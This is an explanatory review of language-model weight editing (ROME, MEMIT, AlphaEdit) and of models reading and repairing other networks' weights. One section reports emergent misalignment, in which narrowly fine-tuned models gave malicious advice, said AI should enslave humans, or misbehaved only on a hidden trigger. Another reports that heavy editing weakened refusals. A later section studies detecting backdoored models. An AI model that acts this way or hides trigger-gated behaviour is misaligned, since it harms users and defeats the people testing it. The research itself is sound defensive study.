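| Targeted editing | a few weight matrices, by calculation | in every later use |

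Fine-tuning trains the model on new examples, using the same kind of gradient step as ordinary training. The developer chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change. In a targeted edit, also called model editing, a person or a program works out a change to the weights that should alter one fact and leave the rest alone.

Activation steering adds a fixed direction v to a layer's activations h:

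```
h' = h + a*v
```

The number a sets the strength. A common way to find v is to subtract the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for its opposite. If a layer averages (3, 1) on polite prompts and (1, 1) on rude ones, the difference is (2, 0), and adding some of it should make the answers more polite. The weights file doesn't change, so the developer can switch the steering off. But the same vector is added for every input, even when politeness doesn't matter. If a is too large, the model can behave like the one that claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

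Prompting a model and editing its weights can have similar effects. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence on a transformer is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in its weights. The paper derives a way to condense a piece of text into vectors and matrices that a developer can reuse without the text. Unlike the text, these can't be read as sentences.

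### How ROME edits a fact

The best-known method of targeted editing is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed partly to find out how language models store facts. They used a procedure they call causal tracing, in which they ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the words that name the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last word piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that most of this recovery depended on feedforward layers in the middle of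 the network.

They concluded that these layers act as a store that maps keys to values. The first half of a feedforward layer turns its input into a list of activations, the key k, which identifies the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W, and the result, v = Wk, carries information about that subject to later layers. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that one key retrieves a different value:

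```
W' = W + L (C^-1 k*)^T
L  = (v* - W k*) / ((C^-1 k*)^T k*)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, W' | the weight matrix before and after the edit |
| k* | the key for the subject of the edit |
| v* | the value that makes the model give the new answer |
| C | a summary of the layer's existing keys (the sum of k kᵀ over a sample of text) |
| L | the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that the edit is exact |

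The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and C^-1 is the inverse of C. To find k*, ROME averages the subject's key over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To find v*, it adjusts the value by gradient descent to make "Paris" likely while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Once it has both vectors, it changes the weights in one calculation.

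Multiplying the new matrix by any key k shows what the edit does to everything else in the layer:

```
W' k = W k + L * ((C^-1 k*)^T k)
```

The last bracket is a single number that measures how closely k matches the edited key. So the edit adds the direction L to the layer's output, as steering would, but scales L by this number.

### Why an edit changes other facts

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The edited key is k* = (1, 0), which currently retrieves (1, 0), and the new value is v* = (0, 1). The difference between the values is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so L is (−1, 1). The edit is then:

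```
[0 0]   [1 0]   [-1 0]
[1 1] = [0 1] + [ 1 0]
```

The key (1, 0) now retrieves (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k*, so its value is still (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k* by 0.6, so its value shifts by 0.6 of the change, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another landmark, the edit would have caused collateral damage by altering what the model retrieves about that landmark.

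The matrix C is there to limit such damage, but usually it can only move it. Suppose the sample of text contains the key (0.6, 0.8) nine times and each of the other two keys once. C is no longer the identity, and the same formula gives a different edit:

| Key | Original value | After the edit, C = identity | After the edit, C from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
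| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The common key now has almost no error, and most of the error falls on the rare key (0, 1). This lowers the average error, which the formula minimises, but a reviewer who worries about rare failures might prefer the first edit.

In a real layer, the keys have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs overlap much less than these, though keys for related subjects tend to overlap more. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between internal representations are the main source of an edit's side effects. These correlations may not match the relationships people expect, so a person can't easily list in advance which facts an edit might change.

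### From one fact to 10,000

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits that each introduce a false fact. One edit changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. When two rival methods made the same edit, the model also described Millikan as a medical scientist.

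ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT calculates a joint change for all the new facts and spreads it over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). It also replaces ROME's exact edit with a compromise between the new facts and the old keys:

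```
change in W = R K^T (C + K K^T)^-1
```

Here K contains the keys for all the new facts, R contains the differences between their new and old values, and C includes a weight that the developer chooses. If C is the identity and the only new fact is the one from the example above, the edit makes half the intended change, so (1, 0) retrieves (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT partly makes up for this by using later layers to add what is still missing.

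The table gives CounterFact scores in percent. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so a model whose knowledge has been scrambled would score about 50.

| Model and method | Edit succeeds | Succeeds when rephrased | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact by fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
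| GPT-2 XL, one fact by ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts by ROME in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts by MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEMIT's result is impressive for a method that doesn't train the network further. However, the score for neighbouring facts fell by almost ten points, so the developer of a heavily edited model would have to check for damage as well as for the new facts.

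### Consequences of a changed fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models update facts that follow from an edit. For example, if Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, his league changes and so, probably, does the country he lives in. The editing methods' average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, even though the paper counted only edits that had worked and test questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand.

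Models did well when a question used another name for the same subject, but much worse when they had to combine the new fact with others. The results were especially poor for popular subjects, which have more connected facts. After ROME edits, GPT-J's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The model kept its old answer in 20% to 27% of the ROME failures that the researchers examined. In the rest, it avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

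Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the weight edits. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 29 points higher than ROME. This is probably because the model can use a stated fact in its reasoning, while ROME mainly makes one answer more likely when the subject's name appears. ROME edits also don't work in reverse. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change the model's answer about Seattle's famous landmark, so a developer needs a second edit for that.

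### Where to make the edit

ROME's success is weaker evidence than it first seemed that causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, edits worked within the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, even though tracing pointed to layers outside it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to only 94.8%.

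The researchers then tried versions of the task that resembled causal tracing more closely. In one, tracing predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing the same early-to-middle layers still worked better than using tracing to choose layers.

This weakens the arguments that people must understand a network to change it and that a successful change shows they understood it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can probably outweigh information from another. Similarly, a programmer can get the right output without finding the bug by overwriting a variable just before the program prints it. Knowledge that developers try to remove from a model often turns out to be suppressed in this way rather than erased.

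### Repeated edits

Developers who maintain a model would need to edit it again and again. In the two-dimensional example, the obvious next step is to repair the key (0.6, 0.8) by applying ROME to it, with C as the identity again. The repair works exactly, but it overlaps with both of the other keys:

| Key | After the first edit | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.64) |
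| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The repair has partly reversed the first edit and damaged a key that the first edit had not affected. *BetaEdit* (2026) describes the same process in large models, where interference between independently calculated edits builds up until the total weight change damages general abilities. Recording earlier edits and protecting them reduces the problem.

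How quickly a model fails depends heavily on the editing method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that 25 sequential ROME edits to GPT-2 XL reduced the scores for both earlier edits and unrelated facts to zero, while MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. But MEMIT also degrades a model eventually. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, and found that performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

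*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect old knowledge. Before applying a change, it removes every part of the change that would affect a chosen set of old keys:

```
W' = W + D P,   where P k = 0 for every protected key k
```

D is the proposed change, and P is a projection matrix that keeps only the directions perpendicular to the protected keys. In the example, the only direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, −0.6). An edit along it can give (1, 0) its new value without changing the value of (0.6, 0.8). But (0, 1) isn't protected, and its value changes to (0.75, 0.25). If the developer protected (0, 1) as well, no directions would be left and no edit would be possible.

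A real layer has far more room, but its protected keys come from a limited sample of text. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main scores after 2,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, 99% of the edits succeeded, but the score for neighbouring facts fell from 89% to 69%. The mathematical guarantee therefore didn't cover many of the facts a user would want to keep.

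The researchers then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, success on CounterFact had fallen to about 49% in all four models. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had really recovered or the evaluation was faulty. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the full sequence. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at refusing unsafe requests while answering harmless ones. A developer who was only correcting facts could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

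Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit had almost no effect on Phi-3 and worked poorly on Gemma-2, two newer models. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each feedforward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which probably rescales the edit in a way the formula doesn't allow for. Edited models also often wrote incoherent text, even when their edit scores were high. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the fault lay in the method or in its published code.

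### Scores under realistic conditions

An edited model can score well on tests but write incoherent text, because most tests compare the probabilities of two answers or check only a few words. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then asked the same questions as a user would. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

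Two practices in earlier tests accounted for most of the difference. One was teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer before it predicts the rest. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that gets the first name wrong is still given the right one and can then score well on the surname. The other was cutting the model's output to the length of the right answer. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which would be marked correct after the cut. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its answer lowered the success rate from 95% to 48%, with everything else unchanged.

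When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it destroyed most of the models' knowledge of unrelated subjects. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, preserved unrelated facts perfectly but answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

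Newer methods reportedly hold up through many more edits. *HoReN* (2026) describes a method that looks up stored edits by similarity, and reports that more than 99% of 50,000 edits kept working on Llama-3.1-8B. More than 91% still worked when rephrased, and the score for unrelated facts fell from 1.00 to 0.89. The method in *SCAN* (2026) preserved a model's general abilities through 3,000 edits, in tests where MEMIT's accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000.

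These results suggest that large numbers of edits need not ruin a model. But they come from the methods' own developers, and scores depend heavily on how success is measured. HoReN's figures are for zsRE, a set of short factual questions on which Yang and colleagues found that average success fell from 96% to 44% under realistic grading. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could use new facts while following instructions. Its method outperformed the alternatives over short sequences of edits, but its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B had dropped to 59.2% after only 40 edits.

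Another approach is to design the network so that its facts are easy to replace. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to look up facts in a feedforward block, then swapped the whole block for one that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training. When 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. For this to work, the researchers had to stop the attention layer from storing facts and remove the routes by which information could bypass the block. They have shown this only on an artificial task, but the result supports the idea that editing is difficult because ordinary training doesn't keep facts separate from everything else.

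### When narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can change much more than a fact, and sometimes more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or the future of AI, but when asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

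In a control experiment, users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code was similar and mainly the apparent intention differed, which suggests that the original training affected the model's general picture of how the assistant behaves. The loss doesn't distinguish between "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms its users", since either would make the training examples more likely.

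*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later found the same effect in much smaller models trained on other narrow data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In one model, a rank-one change to a single matrix was enough to produce it. ROME's edits have the same form, so a change that looks tiny in the weights can still have broad effects.

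Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause and found a feature associated with morally questionable characters that was more active in the misaligned models. Steering a model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering away from it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour, so the damage is often easy to repair once somebody notices it. But Betley and colleagues also trained a model that was misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the misalignment.

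### Comparison with a software patch

Programmers fix released software with patches, small changes to the code that alter one behaviour. A patch can change any rule the program follows. ROME and MEMIT change associations between a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person and the sport they play. Meng and colleagues did not extend these methods to mathematical, spatial or procedural knowledge. Fine-tuning can change nearly any behaviour, but the developer has much less control over what else changes.

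A programmer testing a patch can also find every function that calls the changed one and concentrate on those. Nobody has an equivalent list for a weight edit, so testers choose facts that seem related and hope the edit hasn't affected others. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark doesn't check such distant facts because there are too many.

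A developer who has kept a copy of the original weights can easily undo an edit. Someone who receives only the edited file may still be able to detect it. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same row of numbers to every row of a matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer. Fine-tuning usually leaves no such pattern, because it spreads small changes across many matrices.

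Removing an edit from the middle of a series is harder. In the two-dimensional example, a developer could subtract the first edit and keep the repair that followed it. But the repair was calculated to cancel damage from the first edit, so without that edit, the key (0.6, 0.8) would retrieve (1.2, 0.2) instead of its original value. Software patches can also depend on each other, and version-control tools warn programmers when two changes affect the same lines. In a weight matrix, every edit can affect the same numbers, so the safest way to remove an old edit is to restore the weights saved before it and recalculate the later edits.

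## Language models that read, write and repair the weights of other networks

ROME and its successors apply formulas that researchers derived in advance for one kind of edit. In the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT instead let a general-purpose language model decide what to change. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked in plain English what each network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines the term as reading and writing weights directly, using a natural-language description instead of gradient descent.

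Other researchers repeated most of the experiments within the month and added controls that the post lacked. Their results support the basic claims but suggest that several are narrower than they first seemed.

### What counts as reading the weights

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises the post's eight experiments. Astra had much more to work with in some than in others:

| Task | What Astra could use | Reported result |
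|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four small networks plays | the weights as text | all four right |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | the weights as text | all three right |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | the weights as text, one reply | success in all 1,024 trials |
| Write networks that play three simple video games | the rules and source code, one reply | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
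| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of test games | beat a trained network of the same size |
| Find the training language and copying heads of three small language models | Python | all right |
| Tell which of two language models agrees with whatever the user suggests | Python, then attention patterns as well | 0 of 4 attempts, then all three pairs |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, at maths | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 |

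*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic, Matthew Honnibal, who points out that only three of the experiments worked from raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python. The limit on tests is also looser than it sounds, because the post counts tests in "forward passes", and in Kundu's version of the Qwen experiment each pass is a batch of 64 maths problems. Fifty batches contain 3,200 problems, and every word piece of every answer takes a forward pass in the ordinary sense.

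Language models need to run code for this work because the weights of another language model don't fit in a prompt. In the most compact text formats that Kundu measured, each weight took about 2.6 word pieces, so writing out Qwen3.5-0.8B would take about two billion word pieces. With Python, a model can multiply and compare whole matrices without printing them.

"Writing weights" also covers a range of methods. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the writer may deliver a script that generates the weights with formulas and loops, which is much closer to ordinary programming than to typing out numbers. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) compared language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks, varying whether they had access to the weights and whether they could run computations. It concluded that the ability to compute mattered, not access to the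 weights.

### Maps, shapes and remembered names

Goworek and colleagues at the UK's Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in which models name games from weights alone. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named all four games in all three runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they had been using the weights.

Most of the information came from the first layer. Each network takes a 10 × 10 grid as input, with separate values at every square for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt listed what each value represented. If a kind of object never appears on a square, its input there is always zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so training leaves the weights from that input at their small starting values. Measuring the size of the weights from each input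 therefore gives a map of where each kind of object appears. Goworek and colleagues credit Sean Goedecke with showing that a few lines of code can draw this map. A person can then easily spot the paddle along the bottom row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

The researchers then trained networks on three further games. For Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in every run, but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly but never identified the hazards as the ship's shots, and called the game Frogger. In the third game, the player never leaves the middle row, yet the "up" and "down" actions have strong weights. In one of three runs, Astra went beyond the map and inferred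 from this that those actions must fire shots. Astra usually missed the kind of rule an auditor would care about most.

To take away spatial layout as a clue, Kundu trained networks to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights, then identified Pong and Breakout largely by recalling published lists of what each byte holds. It recalled no list that matched Ms. Pac-Man and never gave that game as its answer.

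Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, looked for the same reliance on memory in image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights as text, with no tools. It recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network recognises a truck. The model correctly grouped these four outputs but still named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

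In another test, the network sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 misidentified the network's training data as animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. Still, reordering the outputs showed that the model read the grouping from the weights but supplied the names from memory, which a correct answer would have hidden.

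Kundu found a similar split when Opus 5.5 could use Python. Opus was given only the middle layers of three small language models. It multiplied weight matrices, and in all 15 runs its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text. It also said every time that the training text was English, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. This fits Olah's point about variables, because Opus could work out relations between values from the weights but had to guess what the values stood for.

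### Networks written from a plan

Astra received the rules and source code for Breakout and wrote a network with 20,486 weights in a single reply. The post reported that this network scored 517. Three new networks that Astra wrote for Goworek and colleagues scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote networks for mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515, while its standard network scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra can't have been copying a network it remembered.

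The post compares 517 with the 25 reached by a network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. That baseline is probably weak, since a tuned version of PPO has reached 679, though perhaps under different conditions.

Astra's network has only 815 nonzero weights. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network into Python. Both models could analyse the weights with code, but the researchers told them not to run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

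One of Kundu's networks shows why this kind of translation is easy. In a task called MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out, and a good rule is to push in whichever direction it is already moving. Opus 5.5 put that rule into a neuron. Simplified, the network computes:

```
h           = tanh(1000 * velocity)
score_left  = -h
score_none  = 0
score_right = h
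```

Tanh is an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. At a velocity of 0.01, h is tanh(10), which is practically 1, and at −0.01 it is practically −1. The neuron works as a switch, so a reader can replace the calculation with "push right if the velocity is positive, otherwise push left". If the weight were 1 instead of 1,000, a velocity of 0.01 would give an h of about 0.01, and the effect of h on the choice would depend on what else the network added to it.

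Trained networks are mostly in that second situation. The Breakout network trained with PPO has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. Astra set only 4% of the weights in its network, with a median size of 10. Astra also started from a short program and gave each neuron one job, so a reader could be sure there was a short program to find. Nobody can be sure of that with a trained network, where one neuron may help with many jobs, and researchers have decompiled only small trained transformers so far. Goworek and colleagues also decompiled written networks that scored 14 and 1 at Breakout, again with no mismatches, so the written networks were evidently easy to translate because of how they were made, which had little to do with how well they played.

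*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls such networks "programs in network form". In 21 written transformers that another group released, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. One ordinary PPO update removed most of a written game network's success, so a developer couldn't easily improve it by training.

A network can be written this way only if somebody can state the rules. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could already do this for Breakout. It wrote a Python program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Two months later, Astra could also translate such a program into weights. Every model's programs still outscored its networks, so a developer who can state the rules would usually do better to ship the program.

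For tasks without clear rules, the results were much weaker. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same design | 96.7% |

In Astra's networks, the first layer detected strokes, bars and loops, and the second matched them against several ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. The other two methods had an advantage because they used training images. But people train networks largely because nobody can describe a 9 in enough detail.

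### Repairs and replacements

In the post's repair experiment, the controller drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few neurons in each layer. Much like a software patch for one special case, the new path acts only until the car is over the ramp, after which the original network steers as before.

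Most of the repairs in Kundu's own experiments were more drastic, with nine of the ten edits switching off the trained neurons and running a well-known controller in their place. Opus 5.5 edited a MountainCar network that never reached the top and a lunar lander network that hovered until time ran out. Success rose from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts on MountainCar, and from 0% to 85.6% in the best attempt on the lander. Translating a controller into weights without testing it takes skill, but it doesn't require knowing what the old network had learned.

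The edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B is the post's most practical result. The unedited model got stuck repeating parts of its reasoning, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, hit the limit of 32,768 word pieces. Astra traced the loops to a single direction written by feedforward layers 15 and 19. It removed this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterwards, 33.1% of answers hit the limit, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Russian business outlet Инк reported that the session took about 20 hours.

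An unfinished answer normally counts as wrong, so the old score mostly reflected how rarely the model finished. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that seldom loops, but Gemma's score barely changed. The Qwen edit removed an obstacle that kept the model from using mathematical ability it already had.

Opus 5.5 made a similar gain for Kundu with a different edit. The score rose from 6.7% to 58.1% with 50 batches of practice problems, and to 51.4% with only 10. Astra had needed all 50, since its edit with 25 batches reached only 14.1%. Opus 5.5 left the inner layers alone. It changed the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the reasoning, and it scaled all the output scores by a factor s. The scaling has a simple interpretation:

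```
chance of a word piece = exp(s*z/T) / (sum of exp(s*z/T) over all word pieces)
```

Here z is the score of a word piece, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. Only the ratio of the scaling factor s to T matters, so scaling the scores by 0.6 at a temperature of 0.6 is the same as using the unscaled scores at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a looping model can either continue the loop or leave it, and continuing has a score 2 points higher. The chance of leaving at each repetition is 3.4% at a temperature of 0.6 and 11.9% at a temperature of 1. The chance of leaving within 20 repetitions is about 50% at the lower temperature and 92% at the higher one.

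The scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, which Kundu counts as about a third of the gain. In an earlier check, the unedited model scored 19.6% when Kundu set the temperature to 1, so a developer could have gotten part of the improvement without editing the weights. The two edits also fixed the same fault by changing different parts of the network. As with ROME, a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor found the cause.

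### A benchmark for weight editing

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five language models on 42 tasks under stricter conditions. Each task allows a fixed number of tests, sometimes none. A limit on computing power could not enforce this, because legitimate analysis of a matrix can take more computation than a forward pass. The benchmark software instead traces the arithmetic and flags any run that multiplies an input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another. The score for each task is:

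```
score = gain * exp(-2.23*damage) * (1 - 0.1*edit_size) * (1 - 0.1*tests_used)
```

For a repair, the gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. The damage is the drop on unrelated benchmarks, and the last two terms measure how much of the allowed edit size and testing the model used. An edit might have a gain of 0.6, lower unrelated benchmarks by 0.1, and use half the allowed edit size and every allowed test. Its score would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.41. The penalty for damage is fairly mild. A ten-point drop in general ability reduces the score by only 20%, though many developers would refuse to ship such an edit.

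| Track | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 (on 9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing from scratch | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The average for repairs combines small controllers with language models. On language models, no system came close to a fix found by gradient descent. Four models attempted the four tasks that involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two scored zero on all four.

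The track on impossible edits mixes hard but solvable repairs with requests for knowledge the network never had. All three Claude models scored about as well as random guessing, so a developer who uses one to repair a fault can't rely on it to detect when no repair exists.

These scores are lower bounds, because suspicious runs count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet. For half of the tasks, the solution that proved the task possible used information the models didn't have. Kundu's success with Qwen, where Opus 5.5 could check its edits on hundreds of practice problems, suggests that repairing a language model depends heavily on feedback from running it.

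### Searching for hidden behaviour

Takehi and colleagues suggested that models might one day audit a network without running it, but did not test this. Goworek and colleagues tested the idea by training pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, one clean and one poisoned so that a certain keyword made it write gibberish. Astra could read the weights as text files but could not run code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

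Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the easier case, it detected that a few rare symbols had trained weights in one model and untouched weights in the other, and misidentified them as the trigger. These symbols probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In a harder test with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, Astra identified the malicious adapter in a pair in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than chance when the malicious behaviour depended on a trigger.

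Even the good results came from an easy version of the problem. Astra was told that one model in each pair was bad, and it had a clean one to compare it with. A real auditor would often have neither advantage.

A model trained for the job might do better than a general-purpose one. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take in the weights of tiny transformers, with each row of a weight matrix as one input. They first trained it to predict such a transformer's output. It failed to simulate a feedforward block in a single step, and its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could get by ignoring the block's weights. When it did only the multiplications, one step at a time, and ordinary code did the rest, accuracy on new transformers reached 99%.

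They then trained an oracle to answer questions about harmless faults, such as dead neurons, and tested it on networks with hidden triggers, which it had never seen. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle scored 0.93 on the standard attack and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. Within that mixture, the best handmade statistic slightly beat the oracle on the standard attack (0.93 against 0.89) but scored only about 0.5 on two of the others, where the oracle scored 0.74 and 0.77.

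The oracle flagged 20% of the clean networks at the setting where it caught 94% of the bad ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a hidden trigger, it would flag about 9 of those and 198 clean ones. It did worse when training began from the version that had learned to simulate transformers (0.73 against 0.81), which suggests that it relies more on statistical traces than on following the computation.

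The target networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and larger ones are harder to fit into a language model's input. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates that only 6.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights would fit into its own context window, even with 4,096 weights packed into each input position.

### Checking a model's account

A language model that reads weights turns an unreadable file into a statement in English or Python. The statement is useful if a person can test it without reading the file. A decompiled program is the best case, because anyone can run it beside the network and compare the answers. A reviewer may be able to check more if a written network has a limited number of states. The paper on tractor guidance mentions follow-up work that verified written policies by model checking, which examines every state the system can reach.

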